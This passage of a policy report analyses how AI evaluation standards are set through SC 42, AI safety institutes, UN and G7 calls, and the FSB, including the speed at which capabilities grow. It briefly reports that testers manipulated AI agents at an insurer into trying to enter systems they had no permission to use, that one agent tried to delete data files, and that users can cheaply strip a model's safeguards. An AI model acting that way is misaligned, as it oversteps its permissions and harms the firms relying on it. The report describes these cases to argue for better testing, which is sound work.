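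Fort's low rating for legitimacy is harder to test, because the institutes have not tried to make other countries follow their guidance. They have also avoided the kind of standard she thought they were best placed to write. Their guidance sets no common safety thresholds and does not cover how to interpret results, which any threshold would require. Like-minded governments may agree more easily on how to measure danger than on how much danger to accept.

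The arrangement between the United States and China has produced nothing through the network, which China has not joined. Both countries were on the list for the Singapore plenary, so their experts can discuss testing there. But an SC 42 meeting with 35 delegations is very different from the small negotiation Fort had in mind.

Singapore's proposal is the best test of the global arrangement. Fort thought the arrangement suited terminology and technical interfaces, and placed testing standards with the Seoul countries, but Singapore took a testing standard to SC 42. Her low rating for the arrangement's responsiveness still looks about right. When IMDA published its kit on agents, the project had been running for more than a year and was not close to a final text.

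Fort's low rating for expertise now seems too pessimistic. She reasoned that most national standards bodies know much less about AI than the institutes do. But a committee can draw on outside knowledge, as Fort herself suggested when she proposed the institutes as advisers, and Singapore's proposal used tests that several institutes had already run. How well this works depends on whether the institutes send people to the working group or leave the drafting to people who have only read their reports.

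The proposal also shows that a broad committee may have to give up setting specific numbers. SC 42 agreed to start work on methods without agreeing to set the number of prompts, let alone a safety threshold. Fort expected countries with similar values to find such choices easier. If the institutes eventually agree on numbers, they could publish them as a supplement to the SC 42 document and revise them without another ballot.

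### Guidance without a standards body

The institutes may not need SC 42 if evaluators, customers and regulators use their guidance directly. Singapore has already shown how this could happen within one country.

In May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, announced a programme to accredit companies that test AI. Testers must show that they are technically competent under guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and financially and operationally sound, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). By 14 October the foundation had accredited its first five companies. Customers choosing a tester can therefore rely on a judgement based on IMDA's methods, although there is no ISO standard for them yet.

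The Starter Kit has also spread through the network. The July guidance refers evaluators to it on choosing metrics, deciding how many times to run a test and using models as judges. The guidance came out six months after IMDA published the kit, much sooner than the kit's ideas could have passed through SC 42.

There are early signs of interest among developers. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, cites the network's language exercise when it discusses safeguards that are weaker in languages other than English. The citation doesn't show that any developer now tests its models as the institutes recommend.

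Direct guidance has practical advantages. The institutes publish theirs for free, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of their standards and usually revise them every five years, as Fort points out. IMDA plans to update its agent kit as testers report what works. Benchmarks in this field can become too easy within months, so being able to correct a document quickly may be worth more than having every country approve it.

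The main weakness of the network's guidance is that almost nobody has to follow it. It consists largely of recommendations, and the network has no scheme for checking whether an evaluator complied. Accreditation in Singapore partly solves that problem, but it assesses the testing company rather than each test, so a competent company can still do a cursory test for a client who wants one.

Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers just run public benchmarks or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He considered this a useful start but insufficient, because a proper test has to fit the application, its data and its connected tools. Leung sells such tests, and his company was among the first five to gain accreditation. Even so, his criticism fairly applies to the network's guidance, which covers existing benchmarks and leaves custom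 evaluations for later.

Countries outside the network also have little reason to accept rules they had no part in writing. But their national bodies can vote and comment in SC 42, and trade law gives governments a reason to use the resulting international standards. A company in Brazil or India might follow the institutes' guidance to please a customer in Singapore, but its own regulator would find an ISO document easier to adopt.

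A regulator inside the network could change this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the network notes in its guidance. The EU's AI Office enforces the rules on those models and took part in the agent exercise. If it treated following the network's guidance as good evidence that a test is valid, developers selling in Europe would have a strong reason to follow it before SC 42 finishes its text. The Office would still need something else to cover agents and red-teaming, and to decide what a bad result means.

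## Calls from the United Nations and the G7

In a September 2024 United Nations agreement, world leaders called on standards bodies to work together on AI. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had made a related appeal in 2023, but addressed it to the organisations that develop AI. Neither appeal had a deadline. After the UN's call, ISO, IEC and ITU launched a database, held meetings and issued a joint statement, but nobody appears to have traced a new standard to the call.

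### What governments asked for

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* covers digital technology in general. In paragraph 58, governments ask standards bodies to work together on "interoperable" AI standards, meaning ones that are compatible with each other, and to encourage their adoption. The standards should uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Governments make this call in a single sentence and don't specify who should adopt the standards.

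Governments were more demanding elsewhere in the same document. They requested that a UN commission on science and technology set up a working group on data governance, and encouraged the group to report to the General Assembly by the session that began in September 2026. The UN can more easily ask this of its own commission than of ISO, which is independent. But ITU is a UN agency, so governments could at least have asked it for a report.

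The G7 calls for international standards in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code with eleven actions. The tenth is to "Advance the development of and, where appropriate, adoption of international technical standards". The G7 encourages AI developers to help develop these standards and, where appropriate, use them. Developers should also work with standards bodies on their testing methods, cybersecurity policies and public reporting. The G7 is most specific about standards that help people recognise AI-generated content, such as those for watermarks.

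Under the code's first action, developers should test their systems for dangers including help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. Together, the two actions mean that companies should work with standards bodies on how to test for these dangers. This is a sensible request because developers employ many of the experts that standards committees need.

### A database and a day of meetings

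On 14 October 2024, three weeks after leaders adopted the Compact, ISO, IEC and ITU announced an International AI Standards Summit for December 2025 in Seoul (ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024)). Their joint announcement, reprinted in The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024), presents the summit as advancing the Compact and as a direct response to another UN document, in which an advisory body had called for such a summit. The advisory body's request was specific, and the standards bodies could easily meet it.

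They held a first edition in New Delhi that same week. They had probably planned it before the Compact, since international meetings usually take longer than three weeks to arrange.

The International AI Standards Exchange followed on 11 July 2025. ITU organised this day of standards meetings with ISO and IEC as part of a larger ITU conference in Geneva, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. One group discussed testing and listed subjects for joint work, including test environments, reproducibility, and risks involving cyberattacks and biology (ITU). The list could help someone write a proposal, but it did not oblige any committee to consider one.

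The exchange also has a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports from ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Users can search the database by industry or application, and it includes drafts as well as published texts (ITU). Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* describes the database as a response to the Compact.

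A catalogue like this helps people planning a new standard to find texts that overlap with it, but those texts may still be incompatible. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys gave an example at a UN meeting in July 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. His company had tried to use AI to match requirements across rulebooks. It found that "transparency" in ISO's work meant being able to explain a model, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could satisfy one requirement and fail the other.

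### The Seoul Statement

ISO, IEC and ITU held their summit on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) projected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, but ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reported about 270 people from 49 countries. Attendance was by personal invitation, according to Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025).

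The main result was the Seoul Statement, in which the three organisations made four commitments:

- to take more account of the social setting in which people use AI
- to understand better how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community for developing and applying standards
- to work with companies on training and other capacity-building

ITU describes the statement as setting out "priority actions" that turn broad visions into concrete steps. This overstates how concrete the statement is, since it names no standard, committee or date. The UN's call put safety first among the qualities that standards should uphold, but none of the statement's four commitments concerns safety or testing. The word "safe" appears only in a description of the digital future that the organisations want.

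The three organisations announced the statement at nine o'clock on the first morning, so the later sessions can't have influenced it. In January 2026, ITU's secretariat sent the text to the advisory group for its standards work, for information. A committee could use the second commitment to justify a project on human rights, but somebody would still have to propose the project and win the vote.

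### Standards at the UN Dialogue

In the Compact, governments also agreed to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It is a discussion forum that produces summaries by its co-chairs and contributes to other UN work (Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*).

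The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging agreement: AI's benefits and risks, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The last includes "inclusive and interoperable approaches", but none of the four mentions standards bodies.

Some speakers went further. Costa Rica, which co-chaired the session on safe AI, argued that the world had enough principles and lacked a common way to prove that anyone was following them. It proposed "minimal viable interoperability" and named five things to advance before the next Dialogue:

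- shared terminology
- comparable classifications of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that different countries can use
- methods for evaluating AI in many languages

Standards committees could work on every item on this list, and several already do. They could start from NIST's draft on documentation and the AI institutes' language tests, but Costa Rica did not say which organisation should do what. The next Dialogue opens in New York on 3 May 2027. SC 42 could not finish a standard by then, but it could complete a normal 12-week ballot on a new project if the ballot started by 8 February.

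ITU has been producing standards on AI evaluation. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that in March 2025 ITU adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking the large models on which many AI products depend. In July 2026 an international initiative led by a Chinese state-backed institute began to develop a testing system around the standard. ITU also set up two groups, one on AI in robots and other physical machines and one on verifying the identity of AI agents.

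This was a new standard and a changed work programme, which is more than the Seoul summit produced. But the standard came only six months after the Compact, so drafting may well have begun before the Compact was agreed. Stokel-Walker doesn't connect any of the work with the UN's call, and instead describes how China has organised itself to work through standards bodies while Western executives neglect ITU. Countries that send drafters to the meetings may not need a declaration from world leaders to influence standards.

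### Companies report to the OECD

In the Hiroshima code, G7 members promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies and coordinates economic policy. G7 leaders welcomed work on a reporting framework in June 2024, and some organisations tested it in a pilot (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates*). The OECD's consultation on applying the code closed that September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

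The reports come from AI developers, not standards bodies, so a reader may learn how a company tests its models and handles risks, but not whether SC 42 has started work on a test method. Japan's representative at the Dialogue described the code as a voluntary framework for assessing risks and disclosing how organisations manage them, and as a basis for making national approaches compatible. Japan and Southeast Asian countries, Singapore in particular, had compared the code with the region's own framework and found far more similarities than gaps.

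The framework could still help standards committees indirectly. If it included questions about how many employees each developer had sent to standards committees and which test methods it had offered them, a company with nothing to report might be embarrassed. A coordinating body could also use the answers to find experts. One risk is that companies would get credit for helping to write the tests they themselves have to pass.

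The G7 has since turned to other subjects. Its discussions of AI at the 2026 summit centred on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### How the calls used the levers

| | UN Compact, 2024 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Costa Rica's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | standards bodies in general | AI developers | the Dialogue's participants |
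| Product | interoperable AI standards | international standards, with watermarking and testing as examples | five kinds of common terms and methods |
| Deadline | none | none | May 2027 |
| Reporting back | no duty for standards bodies | developers, through the OECD | none |
| Text supplied | none | none | none |
| Reward | none | none | none |

The main weakness of the UN's call was probably that it named no addressee. ISO, IEC and ITU responded through their presidents and directors, and a joint event is the natural result when three head offices respond. A standard would have had to come from SC 42 or an ITU study group, and governments addressed neither. IMO's request about armed guards, by contrast, gave ISO a specific job.

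The UN also has no equivalent of the FSB's reporting arrangement. ISO, IEC and ITU may report their progress to the Dialogue, but they have not promised to do so.

### What a broad call can do

One argument for such calls is that the UN can reach countries that standards committees miss. SC 42 expected a little over 35 national bodies at its plenary in April 2026, less than a quarter of the number of countries at the Dialogue three months later. The Costa Rican co-chair cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. She pointed out that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. People who speak those languages are more likely to notice if a standard requires testing only in English.

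Wider interest could also affect enquiry votes, because a government that hears about a draft through the UN could ask its national body to take part. This doesn't help with Singapore's project on testing generative AI, which will not go through an enquiry.

A political call can also give rival standards bodies a reason to cooperate. ITU's F.748.44 and Singapore's project in SC 42 both cover AI benchmarking. If they develop separately, a company could end up running two sets of tests for much the same purpose. The Compact gives officials a text to cite when they ask the two organisations to coordinate. The Seoul Statement would have been a good place to promise that coordination, but it mentions neither benchmarking document.

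Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, considers binding global rules on AI essentially unachievable in the current political climate. If he is right, comparing the Compact with a treaty would be unfair. A weak call may be the most that 193 governments could agree on, and they gave up very little to make it.

But governments agreed more on the wording than on its meaning. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements to the Dialogue, whereas Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not. A committee that tried to write requirements to "uphold" human rights would face this difference, even though world leaders had already endorsed the phrase.

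Governments may also want something other than safety standards from the UN. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Poor countries can reasonably want training and computing power, but a campaign for evaluation standards that relies on UN declarations may lead to more training workshops instead of standards.

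The next Dialogue could be more specific. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the Dialogue's co-chairs will be expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas, but warns that including every country makes agreement harder. One co-chair is from South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit and should know the standards bodies well.

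### How to tell whether a call worked

A rise in the number of standards after a call is poor evidence that the call caused it. In its 2024 plan, published before the Compact, NIST counted 61 SC 42 documents published or in progress. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 in late 2025, about a third more, but the two counts may use different methods. Companies were rapidly adopting generative AI in those years, and Europe needed standards for its AI Act, so the count might have risen just as quickly without the Compact.

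A new work item proposal that cites the Compact would be slightly better evidence, but proposers have an incentive to cite whatever sounds authoritative, even for projects planned years earlier. Stronger evidence would be minutes showing that a committee rejected or postponed a subject before the call and took it up afterwards, and that members gave the call as their reason. Changes between dated versions of the committee's strategic business plan would help confirm this.

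Voting records could also show an effect. If several national bodies that had abstained from votes on AI testing began to vote yes or name experts after their governments attended the Dialogue, it would be worth asking them why. Countries that joined SC 42 for the first time could also be asked why they joined.

Any such test is difficult for the Compact because its call covers every AI standard, leaving no comparable subjects outside it. A narrow request is easier to check. For example, the FSB asked ISO to remove Swift's role from the company identifier, and anyone can compare the drafts from before and after the request. If the Dialogue in May 2027 asked ITU and SC 42 to agree on how to report benchmark results, people could check the next drafts of both documents in the same way.

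## Proposals for an AI coordinating board, and whether standards bodies could deliver

Nobody is responsible for following up the UN's call to standards bodies. A permanent coordinating board for AI could do it, and the best-known proposal for one is modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The analogy is only partial, because few governments have regulators with the kind of power over AI developers that supervisors have over banks. Even a strong board would have to choose its requests carefully, since ISO committees work too slowly to write detailed tests for the newest models.

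### A stability board and a taskforce

In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox*, an article in Foreign Affairs. National regulators and international standard-setters would support the board. It would deal directly with large technology companies, much as financial authorities deal with the biggest banks. It would pool expertise to prevent or respond to AI crises, and make it harder for companies to exploit differences between countries' rules.

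Bremmer and Suleyman only sketched the board, alongside a scientific panel and a forum for the major AI powers. They did not specify which standards bodies it would address or what it would do if one refused a request. Its authority would come from the governments behind it, so it would have to rely on the powers those governments already had.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) makes a narrower and more detailed proposal. It calls for an EU taskforce to write and update standards for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The members would be technical experts from universities, civil society, evaluation companies and regulators, along with government experts serving in a personal capacity. The research organisation RAND circulated the working paper before formal peer review.

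The AI Act sets up two bodies that could host such a taskforce. One is the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of industry and whose duties already include helping to develop evaluation methods. The other is the advisory forum, which admits industry experts and gives CEN a permanent seat. CEN could then pass the taskforce's texts on to ISO.

But the taskforce would not depend on either of them. It would publish its own standards and revise them about every 12 months, or sooner if experts raised an alert. Its influence would come mainly from the AI Office, which can demand information from a developer, require it to reduce a risk, take a model off the market or impose a fine. Developers would also promise the taskforce access, including to versions of their models without safety features, so that evaluators could see everything a model can do.

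Paskov and colleagues wanted the taskforce's standards to secure four qualities in an evaluation:

- internal validity: the result is true in the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method
- external validity: the result is a good guide to what the model does elsewhere
- reproducibility: the same data, code and conditions give consistent results
- portability: other organisations can run the test on their own equipment

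External validity is often the hardest to achieve. According to Paskov and colleagues, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing the model's safeguards, which they can do cheaply with some extra training. A standard could have required Meta to test the model without its safeguards too.

The taskforce would also approve outside evaluators and audit the results of evaluations. For part of this role, Paskov and colleagues drew on an earlier proposal for an AI audit oversight board modelled on the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. Combining these roles is risky because a group that writes the standard, chooses who may apply it and checks their work will find it hard to admit that the standard was poor. Paskov and colleagues warn that standards could create a false sense of security, especially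 since it is hard to tell whether they work. They also worry that extra procedures would discourage new evaluators when skilled ones are already scarce.

### Is AI like finance?

The FSB's members include the authorities that later put financial standards into law, and the FSB deals with only a few standard-setters, most of them made up of public officials. An AI board would start with fewer of these advantages.

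| | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can members enforce the standards? | usually, through bank supervision and securities law | the EU's AI Office can for the most capable models, but many countries have no such regulator |
| How many standards bodies are there? | few, with their chairs in the FSB's Plenary | at least seven, as well as industry groups and government institutes that publish similar texts |
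| Are they public? | mostly, though the accounting boards are private | ITU is a UN agency, but ISO, IEC, IEEE and the European bodies are not part of any government |
| Can a government decide its country's vote? | often, because its own officials sit on the committee | often not, because private members may shape the national position |

The first difference is the most serious. In 2024 the EU was the only jurisdiction that could require evaluations of general-purpose models, according to Paskov and colleagues. Two years later the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 ministers in a letter that many countries still had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported. Ministers from those countries could support a request to ISO but could not promise that their regulators would use the resulting standard.

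A central bank that agrees to something at the FSB can instruct its own representative on the Basel Committee. But if the US government joined an AI board and supported a request, the private-sector committee INCITS/AI could still oppose it in SC 42 (last row of the table).

Still, not every member of a board would need strong powers. One American office started the work on company identifiers by promising to require a suitable code. The AI Office could make a similar promise about evaluations. Paskov and colleagues cite older projections that put the EU's share of the AI market at 15–22%, which they consider a strong incentive for developers to meet its standards. That is plausible, unless developers find it cheaper to keep their best models out of Europe.

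Finance also shows that having legal power is not enough, since the SEC never used its power to get a common rule on loan losses. A board of AI regulators would face the same problem whenever a member's own industry preferred a separate standard.

### The FSB's own work on AI

Meanwhile, on 10 June 2026, the FSB published a draft of twelve "sound practices" on AI for the banks, insurers and other financial firms it already covers. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the work. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve, who chairs the committee responsible, said that members had worked to an accelerated timetable and that the final report would be part of the American G20 presidency's programme.

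The first four practices concern the governance of a whole firm, such as the board's oversight of AI. The next six follow an AI system through selection, testing and use, and the last two cover cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The FSB stressed that it did not intend to set an international standard or prescribe one approach. It had not developed the practices to address recent risks from frontier models, the most capable available, but it thought some of the practices would help firms respond.

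The practices may become influential anyway. The law firm Skadden expects them to affect how supervisors work and advises financial firms to compare their own arrangements with them (Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026)). The supervisors who agreed the text can ask a bank about it at their next meeting, without waiting for a law or an ISO ballot. An AI board could easily copy the format, but in most countries it would have no supervisors to question companies about its practices.

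The FSB published the final version on 15 October. It now advises firms to set clear triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

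The report itself contains evidence for this caution. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes how testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The ninth practice advises firms to test and monitor their AI systems regularly, but DIGIT's summary doesn't specify what a sufficient test would be. Banks and their supervisors could therefore use a good evaluation standard if a standards body wrote one.

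Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, went further in August in the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). He warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to damage confidence in the whole financial system. He called on countries to support the safe release and deployment of models "as a priority", and on financial firms to prepare to recover from attacks.

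This was a request to governments, and the published summary of the letter does not mention ISO or any evaluation standard. Most finance ministries and central banks do not regulate AI developers, so the letter's recipients would have to persuade colleagues in other departments. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Its most practical option may be to work through banks as customers of AI developers. If supervisors expected banks to obtain evaluation results from their AI suppliers, many large clients would make the same demand of developers at once.

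### What fifty interviewees thought of standards bodies

Suppose a board existed and asked SC 42 for a standard. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 University of Oxford study, Roberts and Ziosi examined how well standards bodies could respond. They interviewed 50 experts, but only about standards on fairness and bias in large language models.

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people in rival organisations, and people in government and business who use the standards. They chose people with different interests because insiders know the procedure best but have a stake in their own organisation getting the work. Little public data exists on who proposes, drafts and adopts standards, so interviews were the only practical source for much of the information.

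Interviews are good at finding problems and the reasons for them, but they cannot show how common each opinion is. Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their case represents all of AI. Fairness involves more moral disagreement than, say, testing whether a model can break into a computer, so the interviews may make standardisation look harder than it would be for some safety subjects. But fairness is a relatively mature field, and a committee writing about newer dangers would have less research to draw on.

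The interviewees thought that ISO, IEC and ITU had a strong reputation, sound procedures, broad international membership and a record of standards that people use. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating and 25 observing countries in SC 42, up from 31 and 16 in late 2020. The larger membership helps the committee's legitimacy but makes a campaign harder. If all 45 participating countries voted on a proposal, it would need 30 votes in favour, and the nine countries in the network of AI institutes could supply at most nine.

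The first weakness interviewees described was that few firms use the published standards. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, is a partial exception. Industry groups and government institutes also publish documents that serve much the same purpose as formal standards, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification could help, but a certificate for a language model may soon lose its value because developers keep changing the model. Some interviewees therefore preferred certifying the organisation rather than the model.

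Market pressure on AI developers is also weaker than it was on the companies that supplied armed guards to ships. A few large shipowners could insist on certificates, whereas customers for general-purpose models are spread across every industry and depend on a handful of developers. This is a reason to doubt how much banks alone could achieve.

The second weakness concerned values. A standards committee expects members to settle disagreements on technical grounds, which doesn't work well for fairness. One interviewee cited the American four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. In the earlier example of hiring software that shortlists 30% of men and 25% of women, the ratio is

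25 ÷ 30 ≈ 83%

so the software would pass. According to the interviewee, however, deploying a system under a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. An international committee may therefore have to leave the acceptable level to national law.

Language models also make bias harder to measure. Hiring software that accepts or rejects applicants produces acceptance rates that can be compared between groups, but a chatbot produces text, and its bias may lie in how it describes people. Many standards on bias were written for the simpler kind of system. ISO/IEC TS 12791, for example, covers sources of bias, statistical measures and ways to reduce it, but does not focus on language models.

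Participation was uneven too. Charities, small companies and countries in the global South struggled to pay for the time that standards work takes. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil society experts can barely manage five. Companies with offices in many countries can also place experts on several national committees and so influence more than one vote.

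Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Someone who joined at the start of a fast project might feel ready to contribute just as it ended. Efforts to include more people had also slowed the work, because some could attend only occasionally and reopened questions that the group had almost settled.

According to the interviewees, OpenAI and several other developers of advanced models were largely absent from standards committees. Roberts and Ziosi attribute this to the kind of standard involved. Companies needed to agree on internet standards because computers that followed different rules could not have exchanged data. A developer can sell a model without following any standard on bias, so it has less reason to send engineers to a committee. This is an argument for an AI board to offer these developers a reward from regulators,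 since a request alone gives them nothing to gain.

### What to standardise, and where

Roberts and Ziosi considered whether newer organisations should replace the traditional standards bodies, as largely happened for the internet. They rejected this for AI because standards that protect outsiders need pressure from governments, and ISO and its counterparts already have links with regulators and certification companies. They also doubted that the traditional bodies could speed up without weakening the consensus that makes their standards acceptable.

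They recommend a division of labour instead. ISO and similar bodies should cover "trailing-edge" subjects, where people already understand the problem, and concentrate on management and procedure. Government institutes and industry consortia should write the "leading-edge" technical detail, such as the latest methods for testing a model. For example, MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks that an evaluator could use when following a process set out in an ISO standard.

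This requires the two groups to coordinate. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, another multi-company group, already have liaison arrangements with the ISO and IEC committees on AI. Roberts and Ziosi found that relations with the government institutes looked weak, and the institutes' 2026 guidance suggests that little has changed.

The advice fits the work SC 42 has been able to start. Singapore's project covers methods for testing generative AI but leaves out detailed numbers, so it is fairly procedural. The main objection is that consortia often include the companies that sell the models. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's quicker procedures invite corporate influence, and the same companies could have more influence in a consortium, where no national body can vote against them. The most sensitive tests should therefore come from public institutes or independent researchers where possible.

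### The speed problem

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and AI can change a great deal in that time. Some standards, such as the one for company identifiers, are quicker, but these figures are reasonable for planning.

One measure of the change is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length doubles roughly every four months. UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter 80% success rate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

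If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a standard that takes *m* months spans *m*/*d* doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*)

The table also gives results for a seven-month doubling time, roughly the average for 2019–2025 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Time to write the standard | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length | Doublings at seven months each | Growth in task length |
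|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times | 2.6 | 6 times |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 36 months | 9 | 512 times | 5.1 | 35 times |

If a model could do one-hour tasks when the work began, a model released three years later could do tasks of 512 hours (nearly 13 working weeks) at the faster rate, or about 35 hours at the slower rate. The result depends too heavily on the doubling time for 512 hours to be treated as a forecast.

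In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which was about the level of the strongest model it had tested. Nobody can therefore confirm from those tasks alone that the horizon is still doubling every four months. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long also isn't 23 times as dangerous or biased.

METR's difficulty is good evidence of how test methods become outdated. Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour when a committee starts to standardise a set of tasks, the longest of which take a person 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, then after 16 months the best model completes half of the longest tasks and most of the others. If the committee needs 18 months, the test it publishes will already be much less able to distinguish between strong models.

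A committee can replace tasks while it is drafting, but it has less freedom near the end and none once the final draft has gone out. The published text may then stand for about five years before a routine revision, long enough for another 15 doublings at the faster rate. The years in use may therefore matter more than the drafting time that critics of ISO usually complain about.

Standards for an evaluation process last longer than a fixed set of test questions, which becomes less useful each time a model improves. A rule that evaluators must record the model's version, its tools and the number of attempts works for both one-hour tasks and tasks that take weeks. So does a requirement to check whether a test has become too easy. Evaluators have a reason to apply these rules again with each new model.

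Process advice can still go out of date. The FSB dropped its comparison between AI and employees after only four months, in response to the technology, comments on the draft and firms' growing interest in agents. If the comparison had been in an ISO standard, the committee could not have removed it so quickly.

### Ways round the delay

A coordinating board could ask for a shorter procedure. ISO's adoption process for finished texts takes 16 weeks of voting, about as long as one doubling at the faster rate. The Publicly Available Specification on armed guards took less than seven months. Roberts and Ziosi consider such routes still slow for AI and worry about the lighter scrutiny. The concern about scrutiny is stronger, because a test that a developer designed to suit its own model could mislead regulators for years, while a few months' delay does little harm to a standard on record-keeping.

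Early revision is more promising for texts that many people already use. A committee does not have to wait five years, and a board could ask for a review after one, as Paskov and colleagues suggest for their taskforce. At the faster rate, there would still be three doublings in that year. Each ISO revision also needs new ballots, and companies may have to pay for another audit. If a committee changes the text too often, small firms may stop trying to keep up.

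The technical detail of test methods is best kept outside the standard. SC 42 could require evaluators to use a suitable method from a current list maintained by a group of institutes. If a developer had trained a model on a benchmark's answers, the institutes could remove that benchmark within days, without a vote by national bodies.

But national bodies would then approve a standard whose practical content others could change later. SC 42 could reduce this problem by putting the conditions for listing a method into the standard. The four qualities that Paskov and colleagues propose would be a sensible start. For example, the standard could require that at least two independent laboratories have reproduced a method's results, and that the institutes publish their reasons for adding or removing it.

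Regulators would need to decide how much legal weight to give the list. The European Commission, which assesses each standard before giving it legal effect, could not assess a test that the institutes had not yet written. It might accept the procedure in the standard and review each new test separately. But without enough skilled staff to do that quickly, the Commission would cause delays in place of SC 42.
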